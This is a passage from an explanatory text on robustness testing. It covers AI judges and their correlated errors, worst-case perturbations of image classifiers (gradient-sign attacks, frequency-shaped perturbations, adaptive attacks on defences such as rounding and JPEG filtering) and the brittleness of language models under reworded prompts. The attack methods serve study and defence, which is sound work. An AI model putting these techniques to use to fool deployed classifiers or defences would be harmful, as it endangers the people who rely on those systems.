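If a change to the input should alter the answer, the tester can specify how. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method that includes tests of this kind. One test adds a phrase such as "You are lame" to a message to an airline and checks that a model that rates sentiment does not score the message as more positive. One commercial model failed this test 34.6% of the time.

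### Consistent errors and refusals

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded will pass a rewording test. Cho and colleagues could measure how often a model gives consistent but wrong answers, because their questions came from datasets with known answers. The table gives their results for GPT-4.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
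| Relation held | 64% | 21% |
| Relation violated | 10% | 5% |

The original answer was wrong in 26% of tests, and in about four-fifths of those the relation still held, so the test missed the error. The other two models did only slightly better. The true share is uncertain because the automatic comparison with the known answers sometimes rejected correct answers from the model. For example, the dataset might describe David Bowie as the singer of "Space Oddity" when the model called him its author. Even so, consistency is weak evidence of correctness. The method's benefit is the 10% in the bottom row, where a tester who checked only the original answers would have found nothing wrong.

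Refusals are harder to judge. If a model answers one wording of a question and declines another, comparing the two responses reveals an inconsistency but not which response was right. A model that asks what "apitpul" means has arguably given the best possible response, yet it fails a test that accepts only "Santiago". There is little published evidence on this. The closest result in Cho and colleagues' study is that 31% of the false alarms in question answering occurred because software did not recognise two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent.

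A model loses points for justified caution if a tester counts every refusal as a failure, but it can get a perfect score by refusing everything if the tester counts refusals as passes. It is better to report refusals separately and have people review a sample to decide whether each question had a safe and knowable answer.

### AI judges

Many testers now use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge can handle free-form text that a simple comparison can't, but it sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations still treat a judge's verdicts as correct or apply only rough corrections.

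Let f be the true share of answers that are wrong, m the share of wrong answers that the judge misses, and a the share of correct answers on which it raises a false alarm. The reported failure rate is then

r = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a.

Suppose the judge misses 30% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones.

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of reports that are real |
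|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | 22% |
| 20% | 18% | 78% |
| 60% | 44% | 95% |

When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber missed failures. The model with a 2% failure rate appears to fail three times as often as it does, and developers who investigate the reports will spend most of their time on false alarms. If a model fails often, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the model looks better than it is.

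A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

f = (r − a)/(1 − m − a).

For r = 6.3%, the formula gives the correct failure rate of 2%. If the tester believes that the judge raises false alarms on 4% of correct answers instead of 5%, the formula gives 3.5%. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large relative error in the estimated failure rate.

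The error rates also depend on which model the judge is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Both errors make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is. If the judge and the tested model both give Sydney as the capital of Australia, neither the judge nor a rewording test will catch the mistake.

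Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the judges always err together. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n/(1 + (n − 1)c),

where n is the number of judges and c the average correlation. For ten judges, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches their result. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

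Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* advises measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. For tests with unexpected inputs, the trusted examples should include strange inputs too, because a judge that grades answers to ordinary questions well may do much worse on answers to garbled ones.

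## Random and worst-case perturbations of neural networks

Slight noise doesn't change a photograph's correct label, so a tester can easily judge an image classifier's answer but still has to choose the noise. The tester can pick a random perturbation, without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, or look for the worst-case perturbation, which does the most damage within a given size limit. For an ordinary photograph, random noise may have to be hundreds of times larger than the worst-case perturbation to cause an error.

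### The square root of d

Suppose a classifier has d inputs, such as the brightness values in an image, and uses them to calculate a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The model outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model is a linear classifier, and its decision boundary, the set of inputs with a score of zero, is flat.

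Let |w| be the length of the list of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. A perturbation of length t changes the score by

t × |w| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the weights. The score falls fastest when the perturbation points directly against the weights, so that cos θ is −1. The shortest perturbation that takes a cat with score s to the boundary therefore has length

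D = s/|w|.

In a random direction, the perturbation needs a length of D/|cos θ|, if the tester may move either way along the line. A direction has d components, and their squares add up to 1. Chance favours none of them, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is simply the component that lies along the weights, so its typical size is 1/√d, and the perturbation must typically have a length of about

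√d × D.

A tester who used only random noise would overstate the distance to the nearest error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, so the factor is about 55. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, there are 150,528 inputs and the factor is about 388.

Random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, the image has 3,072 inputs and the cat's score is 3. If an adversary shifts each input by 0.001 in the harmful direction, the shifts lower the score by 3.072 and the answer changes. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the score typically moves by only about 0.055.

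For a single random direction, the factor √d gives only an order of magnitude. Half of all directions need a length of more than about 1.5 × √d × D, because the cosine is often close to zero. Actual noise also moves the input only one way along a line, and half the time this pushes the score away from the boundary. The table shows how often random noise of a fixed length changes a linear classifier's answer on the smaller image.

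| Length of the noise, as a multiple of D | Chance that the answer changes |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 100 | 29% |

A tester who tried a million random perturbations, each ten times as long as the shortest one that changes the network's answer, would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If all million passed, the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate under that noise below about 3 in a million, but an adversary could still change the answer with a perturbation a tenth as long.

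*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) studied a linear classifier with 2,500 input dimensions and found that it could withstand random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest perturbation that could cause an error. This bound is below 50, the square root of the number of dimensions, because the paper allowed the noise to cause an error only 1% of the time.

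### Nearly flat boundaries

Neural networks aren't linear, so their decision boundaries can bend. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the √d relation still holds approximately if the boundaries between an image's class and nearby classes are smooth and nearly flat.

They also considered an adversary who receives m random directions and can combine them however he likes. The shortest perturbation he can build then has a length of about

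√(d/m) × D.

The perturbation is the worst case when the adversary can use all d directions, and random noise when it can use only one. The length needed falls quickly as directions are added. With 1% of the directions, an adversary needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst case, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. As they reduced the share of directions from a quarter to a hundredth, the average measured length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. In another demonstration, they altered a photograph using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered across it at different sizes. The words were too faint to see, but they changed the network's classification to "pineapple".

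These networks are now a decade old, and the close agreement doesn't hold for a single random direction, where individual results vary widely. Still, the experiments suggest that the gap between random and worst-case noise isn't limited to linear classifiers. Levene and Harris's curves plot a network's error against the amount of random noise, so they give little indication of how the same network would perform against an adversary.

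### Following the gradient

A linear classifier's weights directly give the worst direction for a perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient of the loss gives this direction, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each input value, the gradient gives how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. During training, developers use gradients to adjust the network's parameters so that the loss falls. To find a worst-case perturbation, a tester keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image so that the loss rises.

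Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that very small perturbations found by a search could make leading image networks give wrong answers. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a much quicker method, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, just as every input shifted by 0.001 in the example above. Goodfellow and his co-authors suggested that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

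A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be misleading further away. Later methods take many small steps, recalculate the gradient each time and pull back any input that has moved further than ε from its original value. With a step size of α, each update is

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y))),

where Clip does the pulling back.

Testers use such searches to estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation of size ε. This is ρ(ε) in the performance curve that Scionis and colleagues defined. A search can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every failure it finds is real but it may miss some. Careful testers therefore run several different searches, including some that don't use gradients, and count an image as correct only if none of them finds a perturbation that causes an error.

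### The same fog for every network

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test classifiers. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, and each has five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

Corruptions such as fog are the same for every network tested, which makes scores easy to compare and brings the test closer to real outdoor conditions. But because nobody has searched for the fog that a particular network handles worst, a good score puts no upper bound on the errors an adversary could cause.

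Image corruptions can greatly reduce a network's accuracy even without an adversary. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested a standard network on 12 of the ImageNet corruptions. The network's accuracy was 76% on clean photographs but averaged 51% on corrupted ones, ranging from 70% when only the brightness changed to 37% under zoom blur.

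Two summaries of the same test results can rank networks differently. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, a network trained on worst-case perturbations averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. Yet it did worse on the benchmark's usual summary, mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and then averages the ratios. Its error on brightened images was 13%, compared with the ordinary network's 5%, a ratio of about 2.6. On impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, its error was 31% compared with 46%, a larger difference in percentage points but a ratio of only 0.68. The errors on individual corruptions are more useful than either average for choosing a network for a noisy camera.

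### How a Fourier heat map works

The Fourier heat map, which Yin and colleagues used to explain these differences, is the closest thing in image classification to a radio sweep. An image is a sum of striped patterns, just as a radio signal is a sum of tones. Each pattern has a direction and a spatial frequency, the number of stripes across the image. Broad, low-frequency stripes make up gradual changes, such as in the colour of the sky, and fine, high-frequency stripes make up sharp edges and grain.

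To draw the map, the tester works through the following steps:

1. Choose one striped pattern, with a single frequency and direction.
2. Scale it to a fixed strength, so that every pattern has the same length as a perturbation.
3. Add it to each test image or subtract it, deciding at random, and treat each colour separately.
4. Run the network on the altered images and record its error rate.
5. Repeat for the other patterns, and plot each error rate as a colour on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

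For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 images and perturbations of strength 4, which typically changed each pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 points, but opposite points represent the same pattern, so about half that many patterns cover the grid. For ImageNet, the typical change was about 7% of the range, and they plotted only the 63-by-63 square around the centre. This is about 8% of the full grid, so their ImageNet maps leave out the finest patterns.

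The ordinarily trained networks were sensitive to stripes of nearly every frequency except the very lowest. Some single patterns cut accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to below 30%. Stronger ones, with a typical change of about 11%, cut it below 10%, although a person could still recognise the photographs. Generating these patterns requires no gradients or other knowledge of the network.

One reason for this sensitivity is that networks rely on detail people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs from which they had removed everything but the high frequencies. The remaining detail was almost invisible, but the networks still reached 50% accuracy. Ordinary training does not discourage networks from using such detail, which a little noise can destroy.

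### What noise training gains and loses

Yin and colleagues also drew maps for networks trained on images with random noise. These networks were much more robust to high-frequency patterns but somewhat less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. The same trade-off appears in their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Images | Ordinary network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% |
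| Shot noise | 68% | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% |
| Low or high contrast | 82% | 57% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% |

Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural images are strongest at low frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore that detail and depend on broad features. Fog and changes in contrast mainly alter broad features, so they reduce this network's accuracy more than that of a network trained on clean images. A developer who measured robustness only with random noise would see a large improvement and could install the network in a car without discovering that it performs worse in fog.

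Training a network on noise with fog's frequencies can make it worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues trained one on noise that matched fog's typical strength at each frequency. It withstood single low-frequency patterns better, but its accuracy in the thickest fog, which combines such patterns, fell from 74% to 46%. The researchers suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry so much of an image's content.

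The trade-off also does not always hold. A network trained on varied image transformations averaged 86% and beat the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 corruptions, though it was still worse at some individual frequencies.

### High frequencies and the image's own spectrum

Many researchers have suspected that worst-case perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, which would make them easy to filter out. Some evidence supports this suspicion. Yin and colleagues found that, for ordinary networks, the perturbations from a gradient search contained more high frequencies than natural images do. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the damage such perturbations do to an image tends to increase with frequency.

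But the frequencies a search chooses when unrestricted aren't necessarily the only ones it could use. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) compared random noise over all pixels with random noise of the same length made only of low frequencies. The low-frequency noise fooled the network more often, and worked best when it used about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of all the components. The gain is similar to that from concentrating a jammer's power in part of the band.

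*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used gradient searches on 400 samples to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The searches succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high frequencies, so a filter that completely removed one range would still leave the other open to attack.

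Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda fit the perturbation to each image in a study published in IEEE Access in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), earlier methods mostly tried to keep the noise mathematically small. The resulting noise is often grainy, and a filter can detect it because its frequencies don't match those of the picture.

Yoshida and Okuda's method uses gradients to find a harmful perturbation. It then splits the perturbation into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, and adjusts its strength at each frequency to follow the image's strength at that frequency. In a photograph of a smooth wall, most of the perturbation would be broad, faint patches, while in a photograph of gravel it could contain much more grain.

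The researchers tested the method on images of house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to Doshisha University, the altered images looked more natural than those from existing methods, fooled a wide range of networks and survived JPEG compression and blurring better. One measure of success was new and scores how closely the noise's frequencies match the image's. The method is designed to produce that match, so a high score is unsurprising. The resistance to compression and blurring is more informative, because it shows that a defence can stop grainy noise and still let better-disguised noise through.

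*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) also limits frequencies during the search for perturbations. It reports that the resulting perturbations are effective even against types of network not used in the search.

### Tests fitted to the defence

A defence can pass a test by removing the harmful inputs or by only making them harder for that test to find. Suppose a developer rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, so that 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5. Because a very small change to the input no longer affects the output, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction to follow, leaves the image unchanged and finds no failures.

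The weakness may remain, because raising the input to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, and a set of such changes could still move the score across the boundary. A tester who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, use it to choose how to change the image, and then check the altered image on the complete system. This is an adaptive test, meaning that the tester designs it around a particular defence.

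In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. Using attacks designed for each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They also listed signs that a defence is making errors harder to find without removing them. One is that a search without access to gradients finds more errors than one with full access, since extra information shouldn't hurt. Another is that accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation has no size limit, since the tester could then replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

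Researchers have proposed JPEG compression several times as a defence, on the assumption that it removes the high frequencies that contain the harmful changes. Yin and colleagues argued that it should not be expected to work against a determined adversary, because ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes at almost every frequency. An adversary who knows about the filter can search for harmful changes in the frequencies it leaves alone.

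*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. The defence assumes that harmful perturbations consist mainly of middle and high frequencies. The developers deliberately tested it on two attacks of a different kind. Against a small adversarial patch in the corner of the image, the defence scored 57.3%, compared with 30.0% for a rival. Against an attack that shifted colours over the whole image, which remains after high frequencies are removed, it scored 3.7%. The first result alone would give a very different impression of the defence, and the developers deserve credit for publishing the second.

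Scores from adaptive tests may not be comparable, because they depend on the tester's skill and effort, whereas a fixed test treats every defence the same way. Passing an adaptive test is also weak evidence if the tester didn't try very hard. Testers usually run a fixed set of searches for comparison, then add an adaptive test for each defence. In language models too, defences that stop known attacks often fail against attacks designed to defeat them.

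### Would anyone use such inputs?

A classifier may have a worst-case input that no attacker would or could use. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the situations that researchers had used to justify work on worst-case perturbations and concluded that many were unrealistic or contrived. For example, researchers usually keep perturbations too small to see, but a thief who wants to confuse a camera with a sticker doesn't usually care whether it is visible, and may find it easier to cover the lens.

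As with strange inputs to software, the objection is strongest when there is no adversary. An apple-sorting machine will encounter dust, glare and vibration, which are unlikely to line up with the network's weakest direction. By the calculation for linear classifiers, random noise could be ten times as long as the worst-case perturbation and almost never cause an error. Corruptions like those in ImageNet-C are a better guide for such a machine than worst-case perturbations, provided they resemble the conditions where it operates.

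For an adversary, the difficulty is getting the perturbation into the system. The first attacks changed every pixel slightly, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND pointed out that an enemy is unlikely to be able to insert noise directly into a distant sensor. An enemy who had broken into the computer network could alter the pixels there, but could also do more destructive things. In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced a more practical method, the adversarial patch, a colourful sticker that can fool a classifier when it is in the camera's view.

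In the RAND study's scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept radio signals. The enemy would have to change the asset with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces to fool the cameras and radar, and alter its transmissions to fool the receivers. A trick that works on one sensor may not work on the others.

RAND judged hidden attacks a limited risk in the field partly because an attacker needs to know so much, but its own experiment provides only limited support for this reason. RAND tested attackers with full knowledge, attackers with almost none, and three in between, all using the fast gradient sign method. The classifier's accuracy was 73% without an attack.

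| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The researchers also blurred the images used to train the least informed attacker's substitute network, to imitate a different camera, and accuracy rose only to 20%. Collecting and labelling images for a substitute takes work, and a real military system may be harder to imitate than this simple one. But the experiment suggests that delivering the perturbation is harder than designing it, and that keeping a network's details secret offers little protection.

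RAND also considered a defence in which the military divides its training data, trains a separate network on each part, and uses one network while keeping the others in reserve. If an enemy steals the network in use, the military replaces it with one the enemy hasn't seen. From the same experiment, RAND found that this generally does more harm than good unless data is unlimited, because each network learns from less data and is therefore weaker.

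RAND's reassuring finding applies only to attempts to hide objects from the AI system. In its scenario, people review the objects that the system reports, so they never see one that is successfully hidden. The researchers left decoys for later work. An enemy could use them to cause so many false alarms that the reviewers can't keep up and eventually stop trusting the system.

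## Reworded questions and faulty tools: testing language models and agents

Testers can make the noise they add to a photograph as faint as they need, but they cannot scale down a change to a word in the same way, so testers of language models limit the kind of change instead of its size. They use meaning-preserving perturbations, which alter the wording or format of a question but not its correct answer. Agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a calendar or a booking system, need further tests because these tools can fail or return strange data even when the user's request is ordinary.

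### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Angelika Romanou and colleagues at Meta built *Brittlebench* to apply such changes to questions from public benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, merge or split words, or delete small words such as "of". Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing replaces the question with a version written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

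The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. All eight took six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The researchers also tested two of the open-weight models on HumanEval, where a model writes short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

If a perturbation makes a question unanswerable, as with the misspelling "apitpul", a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is brittle. Romanou and colleagues therefore kept typos out of equations and checked whether altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions, drawn from six benchmarks and the four riskiest perturbations, and rejected five, so 99.8% passed. Splitting phrases such as "greater than" was one cause of problems.

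Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most of the other 6% were presumably questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The share of damaged questions may therefore be several per cent instead of 0.2%.

### What the models lost

The table gives the percentage points each model lost under the worst perturbation in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

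| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
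| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

Word-level changes hurt the two commercial models about as much as the small open-weight ones, so size alone doesn't fix this weakness. Padding hardly affected GPT-5 or Claude but halved the smallest Llama model's score. Paraphrasing did the least harm to most models and raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models.

GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored below Qwen 3 32B even on the original questions. Its results are weak evidence of how it performs with more time to reason. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

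The fall of up to about 21% describes the worst cases. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when its prompts had quotation marks at each end, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the prompts also included worked examples, the quotation marks reduced its score to 10.7%. A model that misunderstood every question should still score higher than that by guessing, so Llama had probably stopped giving its answers in the form the scoring software required. This would be as bad for a user as misunderstanding the questions, but a developer would need to fix it differently.

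On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model often got the logic right but copied the errors into its program, such as writing the variable "number" as "numbe r", so the program wouldn't run. It's debatable whether such a change preserves meaning, since spelling and spacing matter in code. Results on GSM8K were more varied. Padding lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, but augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%, so a benchmark's original wording doesn't necessarily produce a model's best score.

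A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because it counts a swap between neighbours as a change, and some of the models were only two or three points apart. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, better reflects the size of the changes. In a list of six, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, while padding with line breaks gave 0.63, a considerable reshuffle. Someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores should therefore test both on messy questions.

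Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of perturbations in each prompt for two of the larger open-weight models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, much as it did for Slope, the hypothetical crate reader. Larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops, closer to Cliff's. Combining perturbations lowered accuracy further. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation did alone, and the order of application also mattered.

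Step-by-step reasoning, which could help a model work out what a garbled question means, made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, missing small words and extra spaces. In the researchers' tests, these changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), so reasoning removed only about a seventh of the drop. One explanation is that the changes also harmed the reasoning, which a judge model rated slightly lower on altered questions.

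### Hard questions and unlucky wordings

To tell hard questions from unlucky wordings, *Brittlebench* uses variance, a measure of how much results differ. For each question, let p be the share of wordings that the model answers correctly, and let P be the average of p over all questions. The total variance in correctness is P(1 − P), and it splits exactly into two terms:

P(1 − P) = average of (p − P)² + average of p(1 − p).

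The term with (p − P)² measures item difficulty and is large when the model gets some questions right in every wording and others wrong in every wording. The term with p(1 − p) measures sensitivity to wording and is large when the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the share of total variance that comes from sensitivity to wording.

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions, each worded four ways. The model always gets question A right and question B wrong, and it gets C and D right in two wordings each.

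| Question | p | (p − P)² | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.25, and half of it comes from wording, so the brittleness score is

0.125/0.25 = 0.5.

In the actual tests, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Because the brittleness score measures a share of variance rather than a failure rate, a very accurate model can still score high. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four wordings each and makes four mistakes, all on different questions. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness score is 0.0075/0.0099, or about 0.76, because its few errors depend on wording. It therefore looks more brittle than the model that got half its answers wrong, and a buyer who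 compared only brittleness scores would choose the less accurate model.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The score depends on which perturbations they chose, and a harsher set would raise it. They also ran each wording only once, so they couldn't separate sensitivity to wording from random variation between runs. In the example, the model might have got C and D right half the time by guessing, and the score would still be 0.5 if the wording made no difference. They therefore treat their measure of sensitivity as an upper bound. They ran Claude at the setting that makes its answers least random, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

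Repeated runs would settle the matter. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on an unchanged task, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives its consistency as

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

This measure is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Its formula and the brittleness score both use p(1 − p), so a tester could measure that quantity first across repeated runs and then across wordings. Only the amount by which the second measurement exceeds the first would be evidence of brittleness.

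### Predicting what a program will do

Programs are convenient for testing a model's understanding because running one gives the correct answer, however strange the input. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) uses CruxEval, a public benchmark of short Python functions. The model reads a function and an input and has to predict the exact output. For example, if a function adds "a" to the end of a piece of text, the correct output for "x9j" is "x9ja".

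The researchers made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions by altering the original inputs. In a separate experiment, they kept the inputs and rewrote the functions without changing their behavior, for instance by swapping one kind of loop for another or inserting code with no effect. They also gave variables common but irrelevant names. The table gives the results for the three most accurate of the 14 models.

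| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Changed inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Functions with every output right | 56.1% | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Rewritten functions | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied on the original benchmark, but GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when the inputs changed and Gemini lost none. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, also did much better than GPT-5.2 on the changed inputs. The other 11 models, all open-weight, scored between 12% and 67% on the original inputs and lost only about one point on average, although models with low scores also have fewer points to lose.

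Some of the changed inputs made a function stop with an error, and Spiess and colleagues tested these separately. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct error only 15% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5 Nano. But CruxEval's standard prompt is a request for an output value and doesn't mention errors. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 81%, Gemini's to 98% and GPT-5 Nano's to 88%. Much of the apparent failure was therefore due to the standard prompt.

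### Memory, chance or harder questions

CruxEval is public, so a model's training data may contain its questions and answers. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out, and a change to the question may prevent it from recalling the answer. Suppose GPT-5.2 recalls the answers to a share m of the original questions and works out the rest as accurately as it did the changed inputs. Then

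m + (1 − m) × 0.796 = 0.991,

which gives m ≈ 0.96.

Memorization could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.2 had memorized almost the entire benchmark. That is conceivable with a few hundred short functions, but another result counts against it. Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original functions and inputs with longer instructions about data types and errors, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 76%. If the model had been relying on memorized answers, longer instructions should not have lowered its accuracy.

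Recall might depend on the exact text of the whole prompt, though. Given the longer instructions, GPT-5.2 also predicted an error in about 4% of cases when the function would have run normally. The researchers used each company's default settings, so the model may also have reasoned for longer in the run that scored 99%. They could not explain the rest of the fall. GPT-5 Nano's design is secret, but they guess that it is a compressed version of a larger model, since earlier work suggests that compression can discourage models from fitting their training data too closely.

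Memorised wording doesn't explain most of *Brittlebench*'s results well either. Paraphrasing changes far more of a question's text than padding does, so it should disrupt recall more, yet most of the models lost much less from it. GPT-5 is an exception, losing 5.7 points to paraphrasing but only 0.8 to padding. A more direct test would apply the same perturbations to public questions and to new ones that no model has seen. If memorisation causes the losses, scores should drop more on the public questions.

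Chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. Claude lost 6.5 points to word-level changes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 10.1), while the 0.4 points it lost to paraphrasing could easily be noise. However, random changes don't cancel out in the brittleness score, because each one adds to the variance within a question. They can also change the ranking of models with nearly equal scores.

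GPT-5.2's errors appear to be concentrated in particular functions. If each changed input had an independent 20% chance of error, the model would get all ten right for only about 10% of the functions, but it did so for 56%.

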